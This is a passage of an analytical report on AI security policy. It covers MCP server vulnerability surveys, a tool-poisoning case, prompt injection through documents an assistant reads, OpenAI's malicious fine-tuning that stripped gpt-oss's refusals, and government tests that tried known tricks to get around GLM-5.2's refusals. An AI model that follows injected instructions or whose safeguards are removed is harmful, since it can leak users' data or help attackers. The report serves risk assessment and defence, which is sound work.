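Most of the large studies scanned published code. Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that they found general security flaws in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six public registries for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. They identified 833 (about 1.2%) as vulnerable and found suspicious descriptions in only 18.

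The two results for poisoned descriptions differ by a factor of about 200, so the scanners evidently counted different things. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many servers are malicious. In at least one real case, reported by the security company Koi in September 2025, an email server called postmark-mcp started secretly copying users' emails to its developer after 15 harmless versions.

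Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took more care over false alarms. He downloaded the code of 14,353 servers from MCP's public registry, scanned it for known patterns and checked 414 of the findings by hand. The scanner reported serious problems in 11.14% of servers, which he corrected to roughly 7.6%. The most common finding was a server open to the network without authentication. He also found that 40.6% of the servers with more than one version had changed what they offered without announcing it. Most of these changes were presumably ordinary updates, but postmark-mcp's users could not tell a malicious update from an ordinary one.

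Published code doesn't show how people run it, so Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested live servers. In July 2026 he confirmed 640 on the public Internet, tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities. Of the 414, 91.8% did not use OAuth, though his sample may lean towards unprotected servers, which are easier to test from outside. Servers without OAuth can still have other protection. Doerrfeld (2026), in *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities*, cites a count of 5,200 open-source servers by the security company Astrix, in which 88% required some credential but only 8.5% used OAuth. Most relied on fixed keys, which a thief can keep using until somebody notices.

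### Flaws in the protocol and flaws in the servers

MCP has had binding security requirements since March 2025, although Syed claims it has none. The first version had almost none. Some of the problems still come from the protocol itself. The NSA notes that MCP has no way to exchange role-based permissions, and that a server can often change what a trusted tool does without asking the user again. Kraishan found that 4.2% of servers with several versions had moved their remote address to a different host. MCP never reveals this change to clients that have already installed the server. Careful developers can work around such gaps, but each has to do so separately.

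Other flaws are ordinary programming mistakes. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one found in servers from five organisations, including Google, JPMorgan and the French government's digital department. An attacker could make a server fetch addresses it should not have been able to reach, such as those on a private network. Web developers have known about this mistake for years, and a better protocol would not have prevented it. But MCP made it easier to exploit, because the address now comes from a model that a hostile document may have manipulated.

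In April 2026, the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about whether the way MCP starts local servers is a vulnerability. The host starts a local server by running a command from its settings, and OX found that the official software kits would run any command they received, even if it didn't start a working server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reported OX's estimate that up to 200,000 installations could be vulnerable, which is a measure of exposure, not a count of break-ins. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the settings.

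Anthropic's answer makes sense for someone running a server on their own laptop, since they can already run any command they like, but less sense for a website that lets visitors enter the command, because the visitor who approves it doesn't own the computer that runs it. The developers of such a website made the mistake, but OX found it in enough products to issue more than 30 reports, so many developers had clearly not understood the risk. The official kits could have accepted only a short list of programs by default, though this would have meant some extra setup for everyone else.

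### Did publishing early pay off?

Publishing early got MCP a lot of free review. Soon after the first authorisation text came out, den.dev's *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec* announced an outside proposal to fix it. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* describes Amazon's contributions to a later version, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) examined the whole design. Anthropic's engineers could not have found all the problems alone, because some appeared only when companies tried to connect MCP to their existing login systems.

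Publishing MCP also gave the industry a single design for connecting models to tools. OpenAI adopted it within months and no serious rival emerged, so developers avoided the kind of incompatibility found among NAT routers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million downloads of the software kits a month. Even allowing for automated downloads, the number of users is certainly large. Because they share one design, a single correction to the protocol can reach nearly everyone.

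Developers have been slow to adopt the corrections, though. The March 2025 version replaced MCP's original method of connecting to remote servers. Later that year, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that clients still widely used the old method and only 27.9% had adopted the new one. Padilla found that few servers used OAuth sixteen months after the specification introduced it.

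Old installations are only part of the explanation. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers he had confirmed disappeared within three days. Some may have moved, but these servers turn over much faster than NAT routers, which can stay in place for ten years. People were constantly putting up new servers, and most could have followed the newer specification. They apparently copied older examples or skipped an optional step. Developers can keep habits they learned from a first version even after the servers built on it are gone.

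Anthropic could have released MCP for local servers in November 2024 and held back the remote part until authorisation was ready, which would have been better than either publishing everything or waiting. Holding it back would have delayed remote servers by four months, or by seven if Anthropic had waited for the repairs of June 2025. Some developers would have invented their own remote connections in the meantime. But most early users ran servers on their own computers, so the delay would not have affected them much.

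### The slower route through the IETF

The first version of MCP would not have met the IETF's stricter rule for its own standards. RFC 3365, from 2002, requires every IETF standard protocol to include strong security that all implementers must build, even if some users later turn it off.

The IETF's work on agent protocols is at a much earlier stage. In January 2026, Dave Raggett of W3C described plans for a working group that would produce a general framework, a protocol for sessions between agents or between agents and tools, and another for agents working together. The group would probably build on existing designs such as A2A, a protocol for communication between agents that Google published in 2025. A meeting in Vienna on 23 July, five days before MCP's fifth version appeared, considered whether to form the group. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*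 (2026) records that the shows of hands were not binding, and the chairs told participants in their slides that they had come "not to design protocols".

Security came up early in this discussion. The IETF meeting request, *Agent Communication Protocols*, listed two drafts on authorisation for agents before there was a group to adopt them. Yao and Liu (2026) argued in their draft, *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*, that current agent protocols lack the foundations for use across the open Internet.

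Nobody has deployed the result of the IETF's approach, so it cannot fairly be called safer. The IETF is also learning from MCP and A2A, which it could not do if their developers had waited for a standards body. Twenty months after MCP came out, the IETF was still discussing whether to start, so a company that wanted its products to work together in 2025 could not have used this route.

### What to settle before the first version

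Different people write the clients and the servers, so neither side can add a protection on its own if both must implement it. Those protections belong in the first version, as do the defaults that developers will copy. Features that one side can add alone, or that depend on experience using the protocol, can wait.

| Requirement | What MCP did | When to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation for remote servers | Added in March 2025 as an option | Before remote use, and on by default |
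| Tokens tied to one server | Added in June 2025 | With the first authorisation text |
| New consent when an approved tool changes | Left largely to hosts | First version |
| Safe defaults in the official software | Left developers to check commands | First version |
| A policy for retiring old features | Added in July 2026 | First version |
| Asking for permissions gradually | Added in November 2025 | Later |
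| How new clients register with a login service | Chose one method in March 2025, replaced it later | Later, if a simple method works meanwhile |
| Signed messages | Relied on encrypted connections | Later, as an extension for sensitive uses |

Even if servers require a login by default, the operator of a public weather service can turn it off. Operators should have to choose this, so that nobody exposes a company database by forgetting a setting.

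No version of MCP can stop a hostile bug report from misleading a model, so waiting for a solution could have delayed publication indefinitely. The designers could still limit the damage from the start by making narrow permissions the normal choice, so that an assistant reading Maya's public bug reports has no access to her company's private code.

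## Estimating what a model release would add to misuse

Anthropic could fix MCP in later versions, even if many developers were slow to adopt them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, so it has to estimate misuse before release. A common measure is marginal risk, which is the risk of misuse beyond what existing tools already allow.

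### The calculation

For one type of attack over one year, a simple version is:

*marginal risk = attempts × rise in success probability × harm per success − harm that defenders prevent*

The rise in success probability is the attackers' chance of success with the new model minus their chance with the tools they already have. The last term covers harm that defenders can prevent only because they have the new model too.

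Suppose that criminals try to break into small companies 1,000 times a year and that each success costs the victim $100,000. (All numbers here are illustrative.) With existing open-weight models, 5% of attempts succeed, and the new model would raise that to 6%. The release would therefore add 10 successful attacks, or $1 million of harm, a year. If defenders used the new model to prevent $600,000 of harm a year, the marginal risk would be $400,000 a year.

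The answer depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the tools that attackers would otherwise use:

| Baseline | Success without the release | Added attacks | Added harm | Harm defenders prevent | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 2% | 40 | $4 million | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Existing open models | 5% | 10 | $1 million | $0.6 million | $0.4 million |
| Closed models that attackers can fully exploit | 6% | 0 | $0 | $0.2 million | −$0.2 million |

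The same model looks clearly harmful in the first row and slightly beneficial in the last. The defenders' gain also shrinks from the first row to the last, because they already have the older tools too. A developer that measures attackers' gain against the latest existing models but defenders' gain against web search will make its release look better than it is.

The simple formula also keeps the number of attempts and the harm per success fixed, but a release can change both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes "efficacy uplift" (attacks succeed more often) from "volume uplift" (attackers can launch more of them) and "target uplift" (attackers can go after larger and better defended victims). Volume uplift can easily add the most harm. If the new model is so cheap that attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,500, the number of successful attacks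 rises from 50 to 90 and the added harm is $4 million instead of $1 million.

### Choosing the baseline

Web search was a reasonable baseline when few people had access to a capable model, but it now fits only attackers who would not otherwise use AI. For most open-weight releases, the natural baseline is the best open model already available, since attackers can run it without being monitored.

Closed models are harder to use as a baseline. They are usually more capable, but their developers can try to block misuse. An attacker may get around these safeguards by tricking the model or splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces, but will probably lose some of the model's ability by doing so. The last row of the table assumes no loss. If safeguards cut the attackers' success rate with closed models to 3%, the release would add 30 attacks and $3 million of harm.

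Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues built a framework for judging open models around marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Its six steps, as listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), are to specify the threat, analyse the existing risk, analyse the existing defences, present evidence of the marginal risk, consider how hard it is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little evidence to say what open models added. They also found that researchers who seemed to disagree had often studied different steps with different assumptions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed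 ones.

One way to show the guesswork is to put a range on every term. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how a given benchmark score would change each term, and a computer repeatedly samples from their estimates to produce a range of possible harm. The results still depend on the experts' judgement. Comparing against attackers who use little or no AI also measures what AI as a whole adds to the risk, which is useful to know but much larger than what one release adds.

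### Deciding which attackers to model

The number of attempts depends on how many people would try and how often. Their chance of success depends on what they can already do. A model that explains basic laboratory technique may help a beginner a great deal and be no help to a virologist.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These attributes affect how a model should be tested. Giving it 100 attempts at a task is realistic for an attacker with plenty of time and money, but five may be more realistic for a poorer one. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that their descriptions of attackers varied widely in detail. The AI company Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, while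 others say only that the attacker is "well-resourced". Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and Z.ai, divides attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. It points out that the tiers affect each other, since a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary users will be limited to the version it released.

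The most direct way to measure the rise in success is to give some people a model and compare them with others who don't have it. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which beginners with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as beginners with only web search. The effect was large, but participants only had to answer questions, not make anything work in a laboratory. The models named in the trial were also closed, so a developer can't infer from it what one more open model would add.

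### When publication helps defenders more

Estimates of marginal risk are often vague about how a release would affect defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether published research is more useful to attackers or defenders. One factor is whether adequate defences are possible. Another is whether attackers would discover the knowledge on their own, in which case secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant.

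"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) argued that AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security, where disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders. This is usually because the software's maker can write one patch that protects everyone who installs it. Nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen in the same way, so a model that helps with biological weapons may do very little for defenders, at least for years.

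A model that finds software flaws is somewhere in between. Each flaw may be easy to repair, but the model can find many, and the volunteers who maintain free software may not keep up. Some systems, such as TETRA radios, are also very hard to patch. But defenders sometimes need an open model urgently. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face needed open-weight models to fend off the 2026 attack on its systems.

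Timing can change the result. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a release lets attackers do an extra $1 million of harm a year from the first day, while defenders need six months to adapt their systems and then prevent $1.5 million a year. The release does $250,000 more harm than good in the first year and $500,000 more good than harm in the second. Giving defenders access six months before everyone else would make the first year after public release as beneficial as the second.

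### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

Open-weight developers often tested how reliably a model refused dangerous requests, but these tests are of little use if an attacker can train the model to stop refusing. So before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

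They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Most of the work used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and gets a reward for good attempts. It had three parts:

- **Removing refusals.** The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and its general ability stayed about the same.
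- **Biology.** They trained it to search the web while working through biology problems from public and internal collections. Early experiments showed that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.
- **Cybersecurity.** They trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had hacking tools and web access, but the researchers blocked sites that published the solutions.

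For comparison, they tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and the closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most help an attacker could hope to get by tricking the public version.

On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the fine-tuned model did roughly as well as these models:

| Test | Task | Against o3 | Against the open models |
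|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose problems in procedures that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

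The model scored above the human experts' score of about 20% on the long answers, but below the expert score of 54% on ProtocolQA. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Malicious fine-tuning made much less difference in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals added nothing. Web browsing helped in only 4% of cases. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too early.

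The researchers also considered repeated attempts, and estimated that the model would need about 367 per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could try that many times, but one attacking a live system would probably get caught.

### How the study supported release, and what it left open

OpenAI made two arguments from these results. The first, about absolute risk, was that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better in biology than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The second, about marginal risk, was that on most of the biology tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)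 reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

The second argument is fairly strong. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. Even so, gpt-oss's lead was mostly small. The lead was larger on TroubleshootingBench, which is a problem for the argument because that benchmark tests the kind of practical problem-solving that written instructions don't supply.

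The first argument is harder to check. The researchers acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release and noted that o3 had already beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Whether o3 counted as High, and so whether gpt-oss could safely match it, depended a good deal on this one test. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in advance, but it did not share them.

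METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9, including a better check of the ProtocolQA results and extra training data aimed at that test. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests fulfilled, all but the one about thresholds. But METR could recommend only things that OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication and asked METR to remove one reference to a confidential draft.

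The study and the review covered only part of the marginal-risk calculation. They produced evidence about what attackers could do with the model, but no estimate of how many would try, how much harm they would cause or how much defenders would gain. That evidence was enough to support a release that seemed to add little capability. If gpt-oss had been far ahead of other open models, OpenAI would have needed those estimates too.

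### Government tests of GLM-5.2

Open models became much better at hacking over the following year. In the summer of 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how many months GLM-5.2 trailed closed models. On 70 short cyber tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Completing the test requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open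 models released between January and September 2025.

The gap roughly measures how much time defenders have to prepare. Once a closed model reaches a new level of skill, defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers can download something equally good. Four to seven months is enough time to patch a web browser, but not to replace the old equipment in a hospital.

AISI also found that GLM-5.2 was cheaper to run, at about $46 for a full attempt at the simulated network, compared with $85 for either Claude model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, cost only $1.19 but didn't get as far. Prices like that could increase the number of attempts, which most capability tests don't measure.

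The study has limits. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also warned that the gap might change, since it couldn't tell whether open models would match the large jumps that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

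CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and reached a similar conclusion, which makes the comparison with Opus 4.6 more believable. CAISI gives each model an ability score *a* and each task a difficulty score *d*, and estimates the chance of success as 1/(1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*)). It then rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If the weaker model had a 50% chance at a task, a model with that lead would have a 91% chance.

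One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and measures how far the model can get in turning each one into a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI had turned off the outer safeguards on the closed models, so the scores compare what the models can do, not what the public could get from them.

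Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended on how the tester phrased it. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused any of 10 tasks that asked it to build an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so it could not tell whether they would have helped anyone.

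CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, let alone one with malicious training. OpenAI's study therefore went further on this point, even though GLM-5.2 was a much stronger model than the one OpenAI tested.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier report had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so small differences between scores don't mean much. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, while the best American models achieved it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

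On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

Whether this added much to misuse again depends on the baseline. The four released models that had already completed the network were all closed, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 offered attackers nothing new compared with those models, but compared with GLM-5.2 it offered an ability they could not previously download.

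The result is also quite uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so their overall cyber rating for it came from ExploitBench alone. They rightly called the assessment preliminary. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

### Do benchmarks predict real harm?

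A common objection to this testing is that a benchmark score doesn't show whether a real attack would succeed. Defenders monitor real networks, and biological work requires equipment and materials and involves experiments that fail for no obvious reason. If these obstacles stop most attackers, a big improvement on a benchmark may lead to very little extra harm.

A developer may also underestimate misuse by testing carefully for biological and cyber misuse but missing the harm that actually happens. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reported that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Scores on ProtocolQA or a hacking challenge would not have predicted this use.

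Benchmarks are most useful when a model does badly. Wallace and colleagues argued that a poor result in their simulated networks was strong evidence that a model lacked skills it would need for autonomous attacks, but that a good result did not prove it was dangerous. Benchmarks therefore become less reassuring as models improve. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers of strong models also need trials with people and evidence from real incidents, though they can learn only some of what a better model would do from incidents with earlier ones.

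### Improvements after release

A test before release measures the model only as it is at the time. People who download it can later add better tools, train it on new data or combine it with other models, and they may not intend any harm. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively and publishes the result, and noted that this scenario was outside the threat OpenAI had asked it to consider.

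Malicious fine-tuning can estimate some of these improvements in advance. The gpt-oss study suggests that the gains can be large where the original model refuses or lacks a useful tool, and small where it is not capable enough. But the researchers could use only the methods available in 2025. Tse and colleagues recommend leaving a safety margin by treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. This is sensible, although nobody has a reliable way to decide how large the margin should be.

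Many improvements made after a model's release will also work on older open models. A better hacking tool might raise attackers' success rate from 5% to 9% with the old model and from 6% to 10% with the new one. The release still adds only one percentage point, but the total danger has grown a lot. A developer that looks only at the difference between the models would miss that growth.

### When small increases add up

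Comparing each release only with the last one creates a similar problem. Suppose developers agree to publish a model if it raises attackers' success rate by no more than one percentage point over the rate with the best open model. The rate starts at 5%. Ten releases that each add a full point would all follow the rule, but together they would raise the rate to 15%. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and each success causes $100,000 of harm, annual harm would grow from $5 million to $15 million.

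The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risk can build up in this way even if each step looks acceptable. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own method and advised developers to consider absolute risk too.

Marginal risk is still the right measure of what a single decision changes, because refusing to publish the tenth model would not remove the other nine. But developers also need to limit the total added risk. A developer could compare every release with the tools available on one fixed date and set a ceiling in advance. In the example, a ceiling of 10% would allow the first five releases but not the sixth. Developers should be particularly careful about using their own earlier models as the baseline. Z.ai published both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so if it compared the two, the second release would seem less risky partly because Z.ai had already published the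 first.

A ceiling is hard to keep because rival developers may ignore it. If one developer stops at 10% and a rival publishes the sixth model anyway, attackers will use the rival's model.

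## When others may publish anyway

A developer that expects a rival to publish may conclude that withholding achieves little, because attackers will soon have an equally useful model from someone else. This is called the replaceability argument. The developer could also conclude that it should be more careful than usual, because when any one of several companies can publish, the one most optimistic about the risk decides for all of them. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

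### How much a rival's release changes

The replaceability argument depends on timing. Withholding a model that would add $1 million of harm a year prevents about $250,000 of harm if a rival will publish an equivalent in three months, and $2 million if the rival needs two years. A developer that uses the argument should therefore be able to name the rival and a likely date.

It also matters whom withholding delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at some rate λ per year, by stealing a model, copying one through its answers, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a foreign release. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is then *e*^(−λ*t*). With Commey's illustrative rates, the chances after one year are:

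| Group | Rate λ | Still without a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies | 0.95 | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% |
| Casual attackers | About 0 | About 100% |

Withholding a model may delay a hospital's security team more than a foreign intelligence agency. But it delays casual attackers most, and they are the least likely to get similar capabilities anyway, unless a rival publishes its own model's weights and makes them available to everyone at once.

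Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, and keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18.3%. With a wider range of assumptions, the share for developer control rose to 32.3%. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms, so these shares are not probabilities, but they show that the replaceability argument alone is not enough to decide whether to publish.

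Developers often don't know what their rivals are about to do. Before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it was unsure whether and how quickly other labs would produce something similar. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) adds that OpenAI could later find out little about how far attempts to replicate the model had got.

The argument that others will publish anyway can also be self-fulfilling. If five developers have similar models, each may expect one of the other four to publish eventually. If they all act on that belief, all five publish, even if none would have otherwise.

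### The most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares the problem to an auction. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder has probably overestimated its value and so pays too much. Similarly, when several developers can each publish a harmful model, the one that most underestimates the harm is the most likely to publish it. This can happen even if all the developers care only about the common good and are as likely to overestimate the harm as to underestimate it.

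Suppose that a release would do more harm than good, and that each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If *N* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^*N*. The last column gives the chance that a developer which withholds its own model will see somebody else publish:

| Developers able to publish | At least one publishes | At least one of the others publishes |
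|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 86% |

The last column helps test the replaceability argument. A cautious developer in a group of five may think restraint is pointless, but on these numbers there is a 66% chance that nobody else publishes. With ten developers, that falls to 39%. "Someone else would have done it" is a much better justification for publishing when a rival has already set a date than when rivals merely could publish.

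A mistaken release is also less likely when the release would do more harm. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each developer's estimate of a release's value is the true value plus a normally distributed random error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release worthwhile, and with four developers the chance that at least one releases is roughly even. At three standard deviations below zero, the chance that at least one of five developers makes the mistake is less than 1%. The curse is therefore mainly a problem for moderately harmful releases.

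Rare catastrophes are an exception because there is little data on them and estimates vary widely. Armstrong (*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, 2016) thinks the curse matters most for such risks, for badly regulated areas and for new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

Developers could take this caution too far. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, concludes that a general rule of deferring to others would slow progress in most fields. That seems right, but the case for deferring is much stronger here because published weights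 cannot be recalled, whereas a mistaken scientific theory can be corrected later.

### When developers make the same mistake

Developers' judgements are not really independent. They run many of the same benchmarks and read the same research, so a test that misses a danger may mislead them all. This makes the curse milder, but it also weakens the obvious remedy, which is to require agreement. For five developers with a 10% error rate, the chance of publishing a harmful model is:

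| Rule | Independent judgements | Identical judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can publish | 41% | 10% |
| At least three must agree | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 10% |

If the five developers always reach the same conclusion, they are in effect one developer. Real groups fall somewhere between that and full independence. If the five judged identically half the time and independently the other half, at least one would publish about 25% of the time. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who used different tests.

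Requiring all five developers to agree can block beneficial releases, even though it does well in the table. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial release, at least one would veto it 41% of the time. A majority vote avoids most harmful releases and most wrongful rejections.

Financial incentives can bias every developer towards publishing. If the prospect of customers raises each developer's chance of wrongly approving a release from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five publishes goes from 41% to 67%.

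### Remedies, and why competition makes them hard

The simplest remedy is for developers to share their evidence before deciding. Outside evaluators can help by giving everyone the same assessment, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. But people can still disagree after reading the same evidence, and the details of a dangerous capability may be too dangerous to share.

A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to its rivals, by assuming that its estimate is the most favourable in the group and asking whether it would still publish. Bostrom and colleagues worked out how much more cautious to be in a simple case, where the true value and the errors both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of one. A sole decider should act if its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two deciders and to 1 with four. The developer therefore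 needs a rough idea of how many rivals it has.

The third option is to keep one's own opinion but defer to the group when acting. The developers could hold a vote, or each could publish only if it thinks most of the others would approve. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments on recombinant DNA until they had discussed the safety concerns. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

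AI developers could similarly agree on a common threshold, such as a limit on how much a release may improve attackers' chances. They would find it easier to agree before anyone knew whose model would exceed it first.

Armstrong points out that existing institutions often do this already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects can safely pass it on, because years of trials will follow. No comparable testing follows when a developer publishes model weights, so more depends on the developer's own decision.

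A company that delays publishing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and it can't easily check whether the rival has told the truth about its tests. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a risky project when one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. An AI developer could likewise release a model whatever its competitors decide. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also break antitrust law. National laws can bind every company in one country, but companies in the most permissive country can still publish what other countries prohibit.

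A developer's interests may not match everyone else's. Commey notes that a company selling access to a closed model keeps its subscription revenue by withholding the weights, while the harm falls on defenders who can't get the model. The company may therefore withhold too much. A company that publishes weights may win users and undercut a competitor's product, while the harm falls on victims of misuse, so it may publish too much.

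### Would safer open models displace less safe ones?

Some people accept that attackers will get open models anyway and want American companies to publish more, so that users choose safer models over less safe ones. W3C had a similar reason for standardising copy protection. Both arguments depend on what people would use otherwise.

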